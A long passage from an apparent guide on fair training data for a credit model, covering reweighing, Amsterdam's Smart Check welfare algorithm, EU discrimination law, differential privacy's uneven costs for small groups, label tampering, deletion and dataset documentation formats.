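Feature repair adjusts the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. The best-known version, by Feldman and colleagues, aims to "equalize marginal distributions across groups", as *IFFair* (2025), a paper on a newer weighting method, puts it. The method ranks applicants within their own group and replaces each applicant's value with a common one for that rank. If the median income is €3,000 in group A and €2,400 in group B, it might assign €2,700 to applicants at either median. The lender can then no longer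 infer ethnicity from income alone, but might still infer it from income combined with occupation. The lender would also have to know every future applicant's ethnicity to repair their income. It would be assessing people on incomes they do not have, which is hard to defend when they must repay the loan from their actual salary.

A more drastic form of repair, learned fair representations, replaces all the features with new ones meant to predict the label without revealing the group. Deck and colleagues cite research showing that many such methods fail to remove the sensitive information completely, even when they seem fair.

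### Adding synthetic records

A team can also generate artificial records for a scarce group. A common technique creates a new record between two similar ones, so applicants who earn €2,000 and €2,600 produce an artificial applicant who earns €2,300. This can keep a model from relying too heavily on the details of a few real people. But 300 records made from the lender's 12 widowed applicants in group B add no information about widowed people beyond what is in the original 12 records. If officers wrongly refused some of those 12, the artificial records repeat the mistake.

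Synthetic records can also hide gaps in the data from the lender's checks. With these records included, the data would contain 312 widowed applicants from group B and pass a coverage check with a minimum of 30. The team should therefore label every synthetic record, exclude these records from coverage counts, and never test a model on them.

### Matching the method to the cause

None of these methods identifies why the groups differ. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) considers this the main weakness of the usual technical approach, which treats fairness as a constraint for a program to satisfy. A gap in error rates can arise because a model predicts less well for one group, because the groups have different recorded outcomes, or because the recorded outcomes are wrong. A program designed to close the gap does not distinguish between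 these causes. It may even close the gap by making more mistakes about the better-treated group, without helping the other.

| Cause of the gap | Change to the data that may help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The file has a different mix of groups from future applicants | Weight each group to its expected share | Cannot stand in for people the file lacks |
| Officers were stricter with one group | Correct the labels an audit has checked, and weight the rest to match the audited repayment rates | Nobody knows which unaudited labels are wrong |
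| Features predict less well for one group | None of these methods; look for new features | New features cost money and may not exist |
| The file has very few records of some combination | Resampling or synthetic records, until the lender can collect real ones | Adds no new information about those people |
| The groups repay at different rates | Reweighing, if managers decide to lend more to one group | The lender has to budget for defaults |

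For the first cause, the weights don't depend on approval. If group B will be 35% of online applicants, each group B record counts 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 times and each group A record counts 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 times. The last row describes a policy that the board risk committee should decide on openly, because if the data team simply applies the standard formula, it adopts that policy without telling anyone.

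Research gives little help with the choice. The review by Deck and colleagues maps methods without comparing how well they work. Of its 79 papers, 38 are surveys and 41 are primary studies. Thirty-five of the primary studies refine existing data, six extend it with new data, and none combines the two. The most common approach, used in 23 studies, is to remove records that seem harmful or reduce their influence, and 17 of these studies also increase the influence of useful records. Only seven try to reduce the influence of uninformative features or proxies. The counts are approximate, since one of the 35 refining studies is a 2011 paper about faulty data for predicting software defects.

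The lack of studies that combine the two approaches matters because each depends on the other. The lender can find good weights for group B only after collecting new repayment data on people it refused. Collecting that data for a sample is useful mainly because the lender can then use weights to extend the result to everyone else.

### What comparative experiments have found

Reweighing tends to do well in comparisons, at least on equalising approval rates. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) applied four methods to three standard datasets, and reweighing improved group fairness in all three. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the study measured fairness in the processed data as well as in models, and reweighing equalises the weighted approval rates in any dataset. Learned fair representations did worse than their scores suggested, because a method can equalise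 approval rates by giving everyone the same label. The method often removed every favourable label on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, and it made every label favourable on the German credit data.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) added known biases of varying strength to artificial data. For models trained on all the data at once, reweighing came second on fairness in 9 of 16 cases, but the improvement was usually modest and the models performed worse in every scenario. Most performance measures were considerably lower for the disadvantaged group, and this difference grew as the simulated prejudice became stronger. For models that learn from a stream of records, reweighing reduced performance only a little and usually improved fairness slightly.

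Organisations may want to correct unfairness in synthetic data that they created to protect privacy. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested several corrections on synthetic data generated from real records with enough random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The noise made models less fair, and adjusting the data before training undid much of the damage. Reweighing helped most with gaps in approval rates and only a little with gaps in error rates. Feature repair was consistently less effective than reweighing. Reducing the noise made models more accurate but barely changed how the methods compared.

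Reweighing affects approval rates and error rates differently because its formula uses only group and label. The formula can equalise how often each group gets a favourable label, but it doesn't account for which applicants the model gets wrong. The lender therefore can't rely on reweighing to deliver equal opportunity and has to test for it separately on unweighted records.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

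Benchmarks like these test models on records from the same source as the training data, but Amsterdam used a reweighted model on real welfare applications. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which applications to investigate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Investigations also burden applicants, because officials can ask for bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing.

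Most of the detail on Amsterdam's welfare fraud model comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished article by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, and from the accompanying methodology, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and leaving out sex, nationality and age. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

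The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
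| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The figures differ because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were recorded as worth investigating, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants who could be wrongly flagged. Even if the model had satisfied the city's measure exactly, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have been about 31% more likely than a Dutch one to face an investigation. If past caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Dutch people, the measure would have treated the effects of that suspicion as fair.

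The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

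The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, in the same pattern as Kamiran and Calders' method. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, this almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The team did not try to correct the bias against men. Full-time parents, who were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, fared comparatively worse after the reweighting.

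Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. It describes such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. An imperfect model generally can't satisfy every fairness measure when groups have different base rates, but better features or labels, which reweighting doesn't add, can narrow several gaps at once.

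### What went wrong in the pilot

In the 2023 pilot, the model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating, although it had been 20% more accurate in internal tests. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

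Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives the pilot's dates as June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives them as April to July. A summary by the same journalists, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, a year later than their two fuller accounts. More importantly, the sources differ on whether a caseworker also assessed each application during the pilot. The joint article reports that one did, but the methodology reports that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

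The pilot shows that a model can pass a fairness test after reweighting and still fail on new applicants within months. It does not show that the reweighting caused the failure, because the applicants were different, the model's decisions now had consequences, and the published comparison is with the original model's results on earlier applications. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. Reweighing would not have fixed the threshold, because the standard formula leaves the overall share of each label unchanged, so the model would still have learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating.

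Chance could also explain some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points would be smaller than its margin of error of 3.1 points. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the gap would just exceed its margin of error.

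The figures are somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. When it repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results after reweighting differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The journalists consider the results substantively the same.

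A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some features, then in March 2022 called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for migration background would not protect narrower groups, such as migrant women. The pilot results do not show whether a more accurate model would have satisfied these critics.

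Ending the project returned the decisions to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, describes the city's plan to add random checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also have given Smart Check better training data, because they show how often people nobody suspected have made mistakes. The Algorithm Register entry lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than caseworkers do.

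### Whether weighting by group is itself discrimination

A refused applicant from group A could object that the lender weighted people's records differently because of their ethnicity. Weerts explains the relevant Dutch rules, which partly implement EU directives. Direct discrimination means treating people in comparable situations differently because of a protected characteristic. With a few exceptions, such a characteristic may not be an explicit factor in a decision. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule particularly disadvantages a group. It is unlawful unless the rule is suitable and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim.

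The objection is strongest against separate thresholds. If the lender approves people in group B at a score of 0.45 but requires 0.5 for group A, two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their ethnicity. Feature repair has the same problem when it changes a new applicant's income according to their group. A reweighted model does not need ethnicity as an input to make decisions, so two people with identical applications get the same answer.

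This difference is real but may not be enough. The lender still chose the model's rules because of how they would affect each ethnic group, and some people in group A would have got a loan under the original model. Deck and colleagues suggest that better data could avoid the political and legal friction of imposing fairness on a model's results. That is plausible for new data or corrected labels, but less convincing for weights, which can produce much the same result as separate thresholds and are harder for an outsider to notice.

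One reply relies on the law of indirect discrimination. Weerts notes that a court could ask an organisation to show that it took reasonable steps to find a less discriminatory alternative, and that an alternative may count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. This search would be hard to do without comparing how different models treat each group. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to mitigate bias, so EU law cannot forbid every attempt to do so. But Article 4a only permits the lender to use sensitive data for this purpose, and does not make any particular correction lawful.

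Weighting can also be defended as positive action. Dutch law allows specific measures that favour women or members of an ethnic or cultural minority if they aim to reduce real disadvantages and are reasonably proportionate to that aim. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this kind of exception narrowly in employment. In 1995 it rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, and in 1997 it accepted a preference that left room for each candidate's circumstances. A formula that applies the same weights to thousands of records looks more like the automatic preference. The Dutch exception may also not cover Amsterdam's weights, because they depended on nationality, which it does not mention.

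US law also separates designing a fair process from changing its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard promotion exam results because of their racial pattern unless it had strong evidence that using them would make it liable for discrimination. It added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races before they give it. By analogy, a lender that adjusts its training data before releasing a model is in a better position than one that changes the model's decisions afterwards, but the case was about employment and did not involve a model.

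The lender's reasons therefore matter as much as its method. Weighting group B's approvals to match an audited repayment rate of 50% corrects a measurement error, and the lender can defend it as a more accurate way to find people who will repay. Raising the rate to 56% goes beyond the evidence and favours group B, so the lender would have to justify it as positive action.

Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sectors, and none of them used these methods. Several were reluctant to use them, and the preferred alternative was to find the cause of a difference and address it directly. The sample is small and covers one country, but addressing the cause makes sense for the lender, which has a good idea of what its officers got wrong.

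If the lender still wants to use weights, the head of lending should propose the target rates and the evidence for them, and the board risk committee should approve the rates before training. The data team can keep the weights in a separate column so that the file still records the officers' decisions. It should also train a model without weights and compare it with the weighted model on the same test applicants. The lender may have to explain the decision to any applicant whose outcome differs between the models, so the legal team should review those cases before the chief risk officer approves a release.

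## Securing data against leaks, tampering and loss

Security protects applicants from unfair treatment as well as from exposure. If someone alters the lender's labels, the model may become harsher towards group B, and if the lender loses its records of refusals, it can't calculate any group's approval rate. But some security measures make unfairness harder to detect. Strict access rules can keep testers away from group data, noise added to hide individuals can also hide small groups, and deleting records removes evidence of past decisions.

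### Access control and pseudonymisation

Access control determines who may read, change or delete each kind of data. The lender's loan officers need applications but not ethnicity data, while the people who test for bias need ethnicity data but not names. Nobody should be able both to edit labels and to approve the edited version. The lender could meet Article 4a's security conditions by restricting ethnicity data so tightly that no tester can use it, but that would defeat the purpose of collecting it.

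After pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, the remaining fields can still identify people. NIST (2023) describes an example from 1997 in a draft guide to privacy guarantees. Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a file without names by matching sex, postal code and birth date with the voter register. She later found that these three facts identify 87% of Americans.

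Small groups are more exposed to such matching. Suppose the lender's coded file still contains ethnicity, district, sex, and month and year of birth. If birth dates fall evenly over 50 years, there are 1,200 combinations of sex and birth month. Only about 0.25% of the 7,200 applicants from group A in the east of the city have a combination that nobody else in their group and district shares, compared with 72% of the 400 from group B. A neighbour who saw the file and knew such a person's month and year of birth could learn whether the lender had refused them. Replacing birth dates with ten-year age bands would protect almost everyone from this, but the lender could no longer check whether its model suddenly becomes stricter at age 65.

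In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the organisation that receives it, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The ruling may help a lender that sends coded decisions to an outside tester who has no realistic way to identify applicants. It doesn't relax the lender's own duties, because the lender has the key to the codes.

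### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person, whatever else the reader knows. A procedure M that adds random noise satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S).

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 1.105 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times. NIST considers values up to 1 strong in most cases, though many organisations have used values up to 20. The values for separate analyses of the same data add up, so ten analyses at 0.1 use a "privacy budget" of 1. Without a budget, someone could repeat a question many times and average out the noise.

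An organisation can add noise to a count before publishing it, drawing the noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The scale of the noise is found by dividing the largest change one person can make to the result by ε. One person changes a count by 1, so at ε = 0.1 the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14.

The lender's test set contains 960 officer-approved applicants from group A and eight officer-approved women over 60 from group B. The same noise is 1.5% of the first count and 177% of the second. The count of eight could easily come out as 25 or −5. If the lender replaced negative results with zero, the published figure would average about 10, because the correction can only raise it. In NIST's example from a real US census district, the margin of error for the smallest racial group at ε = 1 was larger than the group itself. In NIST's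 March 2025 announcement of the final guide, co-author Gary Howarth said that small groups tend to stand out more and so may need more noise.

For larger groups, the loss of precision depends heavily on ε. The lender's margin of error on the equal opportunity gap between groups A and B was 6.7 points. Adding noise to the number of officer-approved applicants whom the model approves in each group raises the margin to 6.9 points at ε = 1 and about 19 points at ε = 0.1. The increase at ε = 1 is small, but the increase at ε = 0.1 makes the test almost useless. For the eight older women, even ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 18 points.

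### What private training costs small groups

A model can also leak its training data. Outsiders can sometimes work out from its outputs whether a particular person's record was in that data. The most common protection is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the training program takes a random batch of records and calculates each record's gradient, the change in the parameters that would most quickly reduce the penalty for that record. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a set length, adds noise to the sum of the gradients, and uses the result to adjust the parameters. The privacy guarantee has a second parameter, δ, a very small allowance for exceeding the limit that ε sets.

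Work on differential privacy's unequal effects on accuracy began with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training gave 97% accuracy on eights and 99% on twos. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on eights but only to 98% on twos.

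Clipping alone reduced accuracy on eights to 93%. Early in training, gradients for eights had an average length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. Clipping to a limit of 1 removes eleven-twelfths of a gradient of length 12 but only two-thirds of one of length 3. Noise reduced accuracy further because a batch of 256 contained only two or three eights to outweigh it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar pattern for people. They trained a model to classify faces by gender on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. It also hurt a model's performance more on tweets in African American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets. These imbalances are far greater than the lender's four to one, but a community that makes up 0.5% of the lender's applicants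 would supply only about one record per batch.

### When the unequal cost appears

Later work shows that group size is only part of the explanation. For a simple neural network, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper limit on each group's error. The part of it that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

1/(share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio).

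The clipping factor is smaller when clipping removes more of a group's gradients, and the last ratio compares the strength of the group's informative features with the noise. Approved applicants from group B make up 8% of the lender's file, compared with 48% for group A. All else equal, the privacy term would be six times as large for group B. Thin credit files could raise it further by weakening the features. This is a limit on the error, not a forecast, but it shows how a large group with weak features could also lose accuracy.

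Experiments on images of faces support this. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained private image generators, used the artificial faces to train classifiers, and tested the classifiers on real faces. On FairFace, a dataset with labels for race, gender and age, performance tended to fall more for rarer groups at ε = 10, with a correlation of −0.73. But it also fell by more than 20% for people aged 20 to 29 and for Latino-Hispanic people, although each group made up more than 15% of the data. At ε = 1 the link with group size disappeared, probably because the classifiers did little better than chance for everyone. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, there was no clear link at either setting.

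The effect of private training on fairness can depend on the measure used. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) compared private and ordinary models on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them, although the groups were handwritten digits in one of the four and people with and without glasses in another. On the Adult income data, it widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. A lender that checks only AUC could therefore miss a wider accuracy gap.

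Noise can even reduce a gap, though not always in a useful way. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, studied noise added directly to people's features. They measured how easily a model can tell two outcomes apart in each group. In the simplest case, where a feature follows a bell curve, this is

(difference between the two outcomes' averages)²/(8 × variance),

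and privacy noise increases the variance. With the figures from one of their examples, the scores are 5.8 for one group and 4.5 for the other. Noise with a variance of 1 lowers them to 4.9 and 1.0, so the gap triples. In another example, the scores are 0.4 and 11.5, and the same noise leaves the first at about 0.4 but cuts the second to 0.7. The gap nearly vanishes because predictions get much worse for the group that was easy to classify. Nobody in the other group is better off.

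Medical evidence on how differential privacy affects fairness is thin and mixed. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies but list only five that examine fairness, three of them by one of the review's authors. A speech model harmed some age groups disproportionately. But *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, which used 193,311 chest X-rays as well as abdominal scans, found only a mild effect on fairness. Results for language models depend on the test. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that private training made models less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences, but did not consistently reduce bias in the text they wrote or in their answers to questions.

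### Reducing the unequal cost

Several remedies change how clipping works. Some programs adjust the clipping limit during training, which can make the problem worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that only estimates an average. Of its records, 60% are 0 and 40% are 1, so the right answer is 0.4. As the estimate nears 0, the majority's gradients shrink, and the program lowers the limit to match them. Soon every record has the same tiny influence on the estimate, which goes to 0 because the zeros outnumber the ones.

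Zhao and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the clipping limit. On images of digits and clothing, their method's accuracy for the worst-served class was over 10 points higher than that of adjustable clipping without a minimum, and 5 points higher than that of a fixed limit. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one and reports smaller differences between groups on three datasets.

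Tuning training settings, such as the batch size, on the private model itself is easier but less reliable. Demelius and colleagues found that it narrowed the accuracy gap on three of six datasets but improved no fairness measure on an employment dataset. Each round of tuning can also leak more information. Starting from a model trained on public data often improves accuracy, but Xu and Chen show that the benefit shrinks as the features of the public and private data become less alike. For example, a model trained mainly on salaried borrowers may be a poor starting point for one used to assess people with informal jobs.

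Giving up privacy would not necessarily help minorities. Nichani and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chang and Shokri in which minority groups were more vulnerable to attacks that reveal whose records a model learned from. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a version of DP-SGD that reduces such differences in risk. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) describes the effect of fairness methods on leaks as a gap in earlier research.

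The lender's corrections can weaken the privacy guarantee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that DP-SGD's limits on each record's influence do not hold for records that a team has copied or given extra weight. If the lender copies the records of 320 approved applicants from group B, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes about ε = 2 for each of those people. A lender that keeps a small credit model on its own computers could reasonably rely on access control instead of DP-SGD. If it does use DP-SGD, it should compare the private and ordinary models for each group on the same test applicants, at several values of ε.

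### Altered records

Changing a small part of the training data can harm one group while barely affecting overall accuracy. If 80 of group B's 800 approvals became refusals, 99.2% of the file's labels would still match the officers' decisions, but group B's approval rate would fall from 40% to 36%. The cause could be sabotage, known as data poisoning, or a faulty script.

Researchers have produced this effect deliberately. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports less equitable results for four types of model, with overall performance intact. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that greatly increased violations of demographic parity without reducing overall accuracy. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tested the effect of corrupting between none and all of one sex's labels in lung scan data, and the gap in error rates between the sexes grew with the share of corrupted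 labels. When information about sex was first removed from the model's inputs, the gap stayed at or below 4.6 points. The lender should not count on the same protection, since many methods for removing such information leave some of it behind.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. To sign a version, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the whole file, and the file's owner signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one label, the file's hash no longer matches the signature. The guidance also covers checks during storage and transport, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

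A signature can't show that the labels were right when the owner signed them. The lender should therefore check lineage against independent records, such as decision letters and loan accounts, and investigate any "refused" applicant who has a loan account. The lender should also compare each new version of the data with the last one, record by record and group by group. If a random 2,300 applicants have stated their ethnicity, this comparison would show that about 18 of the 80 altered records belong to them, all in group B. An overall count would show only that 0.8% of labels had changed.

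### Deletion and machine unlearning

Backups protect against accidental loss, but the lender also has to delete some data on purpose. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, though the organisation can keep data it still needs. The lender needs borrowers' records while their loans run, so most of the requests it has to grant will probably come from applicants it turned down for loans.

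Suppose 2% of group A and 10% of group B have their records deleted at their own request, and the lender had refused loans to all of them. Group A loses 160 records and group B loses 200. Group B's share of the file falls from 20% to 18.7%, and the approval rates rise to 61.2% for group A and 44.4% for group B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.8, although the lender has not changed any decisions. A retention limit can have a similar effect without any requests. If the lender deletes the older half of its refusals, it could lose 20% of group A's records and 30% of group B's.

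Deleting a record doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. Retraining on the remaining records does, but this takes a lot of computation for large models. Machine unlearning methods try to produce a similar result with less computation. As *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, researchers commonly test these methods on randomly chosen deletions, which would leave each group's share of the data roughly unchanged.

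Tests with unequal deletions show more problems. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) used the German credit data and deleted 10% or 30% of records from one sex or the other. Deleting the disadvantaged sex's records reduced accuracy and introduced bias more than deleting the advantaged sex's. Accuracy also varied by method. After 10% deletion from the advantaged sex, a retrained model was 68.5% accurate, while three existing unlearning methods gave between 65.1% and 66.0%. These differences are uncertain because the dataset has only 1,000 people.

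*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) provides a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, with deletion requests that come partly or entirely from one group. It measures demographic parity on new data, because a model can forget the right people and still become biased against others in their group. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines how harm can also spread when forgetting one group of faces shifts a model's predictions onto similar groups that remain. Researchers chose which groups to delete in these experiments, so the lender cannot use the results to predict who will request deletion. The lender's credit model is probably small enough to retrain fully, and the lender should do so and then compare the groups again.

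### A procedure for the lender

1. **Keep group data in a separate store and log every use.** The store holds ethnicity under codes, and a team that does no lending or modelling keeps the key. Testers submit a model's decisions and receive results by group. The log records who ran each test, when and why. Any training with weights must also take place inside the store, because a weight of 1.40 identifies an approved applicant from group B as clearly as an ethnicity column would. The cost is that analysts can't browse individual files, so they may never notice that officers misjudged informal workers but not seasonal ones. If the log shows no tests before a release, nobody has compared the groups.

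2. **Release only aggregate results.** Even exact totals can expose someone. If the store reports 800 approvals among 2,000 people in group B on Monday and 800 among 2,001 on Tuesday, the lender must have refused the new applicant. It could instead report every three months and add noise at ε = 1 to figures that it publishes. The noise costs little for groups A and B, but a fault could go unnoticed for three months. The chief risk officer should therefore receive an immediate warning if a gap exceeds the limit. Outside researchers who need more detail could use a secure research environment.

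3. **Set a minimum group size.** With a minimum of ten, the store would not report on the eight older women in group B. It would also have to withhold the figure for everyone else in that group, or a reader could find theirs by subtraction. This rule hides the people whose treatment is hardest to check. Cross-validation would bring in all 40 officer-approved women of this kind, enough to pass the minimum, but the margin of error would still be about 12 points. If a group remains too small, an authorised reviewer can examine its refusals inside the store.

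4. **Recheck coverage after deletions.** After each batch, the lender counts the remaining records by group and decision, and keeps totals of what it deleted. Those totals would let it calculate that it had approved 40% of group B, not 44.4%. If a batch contains only a few people from a group, the lender should combine its totals with the next batch's so that they do not identify anyone. Totals cannot replace the records, though. If the 200 people from group B who asked for deletion were typical of those the officers refused, about 33 of them would have repaid. The lender can no longer test whether a new model would approve them.

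## Documenting data and giving outsiders access

An outsider who opens the lender's application file sees 10,000 rows and a column headed "approved". The rows do not show who made those decisions, whether applicants had to visit a branch, or which values the data team filled in. Auditors, regulators and later users need this information to judge whether the data suits a particular use. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the lender to examine much of this information, but outsiders can check that work only if someone documents it.

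### A sample entry

The table shows what the lender could write and why each line matters. In this example, the file's owner rejected the data team's plan to drop incomplete records.

| Item | The lender's entry | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Staff collected applications to decide on personal loans. The owner has approved version 3 for training a credit model, for one year. | Reveals that the lender is reusing the data |
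| Population | Everyone who applied at a branch; 20% are from group B. Online applicants, of whom the lender expects 35% to be from group B, are not included. | Shows how far the file differs from the people the model will assess |
| Collection | Applicants stated their own income and ethnicity. A separate store holds ethnicity. | Suggests which errors to look for |
| Label | 1 means that a loan officer approved the application. An audit suggests that officers wrongly refused 136 to 260 people in group B and very few in group A. | Shows that approval is a poor test of merit in group B |
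| Group counts | Group A: 8,000 applicants, 4,800 approved. Group B: 2,000 applicants, 800 approved. | Allows anyone to calculate approval rates and margins of error |
| Processing | No credit history found for 160 people in group A and 240 in group B. Blank incomes filled with the median and marked, 400 in each group. | Shows whom each step affected |
| Known gaps | Fewer than 30 widowed applicants from group B. No repayment data for most refused applicants. | Rules out comparisons the data cannot support |
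| Unsuitable uses | Loans to farmers; any use that treats approval as proof of merit. | Warns a later team that never met the first one |

The line about labels could change an auditor's verdict on a model that copies the officers' decisions, because it shows that the model would approve only about 75% to 85% of deserving applicants in group B.

The processing line has to give figures by group. Overall, 8% of incomes are blank, but in group B 20% are, and an average would hide that difference.

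### Four formats compared

The best-known format is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and how others should use it. Data cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe in *Data Cards*, present similar facts in blocks that become more detailed from left to right, so each reader can stop at the level of detail they need.

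Both consist mostly of prose, which software cannot easily search or compare. Croissant, a format from the AI consortium MLCommons, puts the description into fixed fields that search engines and training software can read. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added fields on matters such as labelling, fairness and legal compliance. The current version has 20 of these responsible-AI fields, including ones for biases, missing data and the demographics of annotators. It has no specific field for the number of records in each group, so the lender would have to put its most important figures under a broader heading.

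The STANDING Together recommendations for health data are the most demanding about how groups are documented. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 recommendations, 18 of them on documentation. Dataset creators should list the groups included, name any that are missing, and explain how they chose the categories. They should also report how many people appear as "unknown" or "other", and whether missing data differs between groups. If they merged ethnic categories, they should provide the original ones where possible. When they are unsure whether a limitation matters, they should disclose it.

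| Format | Form | Information about groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers to questions | Subpopulations and their distribution | Slow to write and hard to compare |
| Data card | Layered summary | Varies with the blocks the author fills in | Readers may stop before the caveats |
| Croissant with responsible-AI fields | Machine-readable fields | Biases and sensitive information, but no separate field for group counts | A vague sentence can fill a field |
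| STANDING Together | Recommendations with explanations | Groups present and missing, categories, missing data by group | Written for health data |

More than 350 people, including patients, from 58 countries contributed to STANDING Together. Their input is good evidence of what people want to know, but it doesn't show that the recommendations make models fairer. The voting rules also favoured keeping items. In the online rounds, an item would have been dropped only if 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item met that threshold. A smaller meeting later removed three items.

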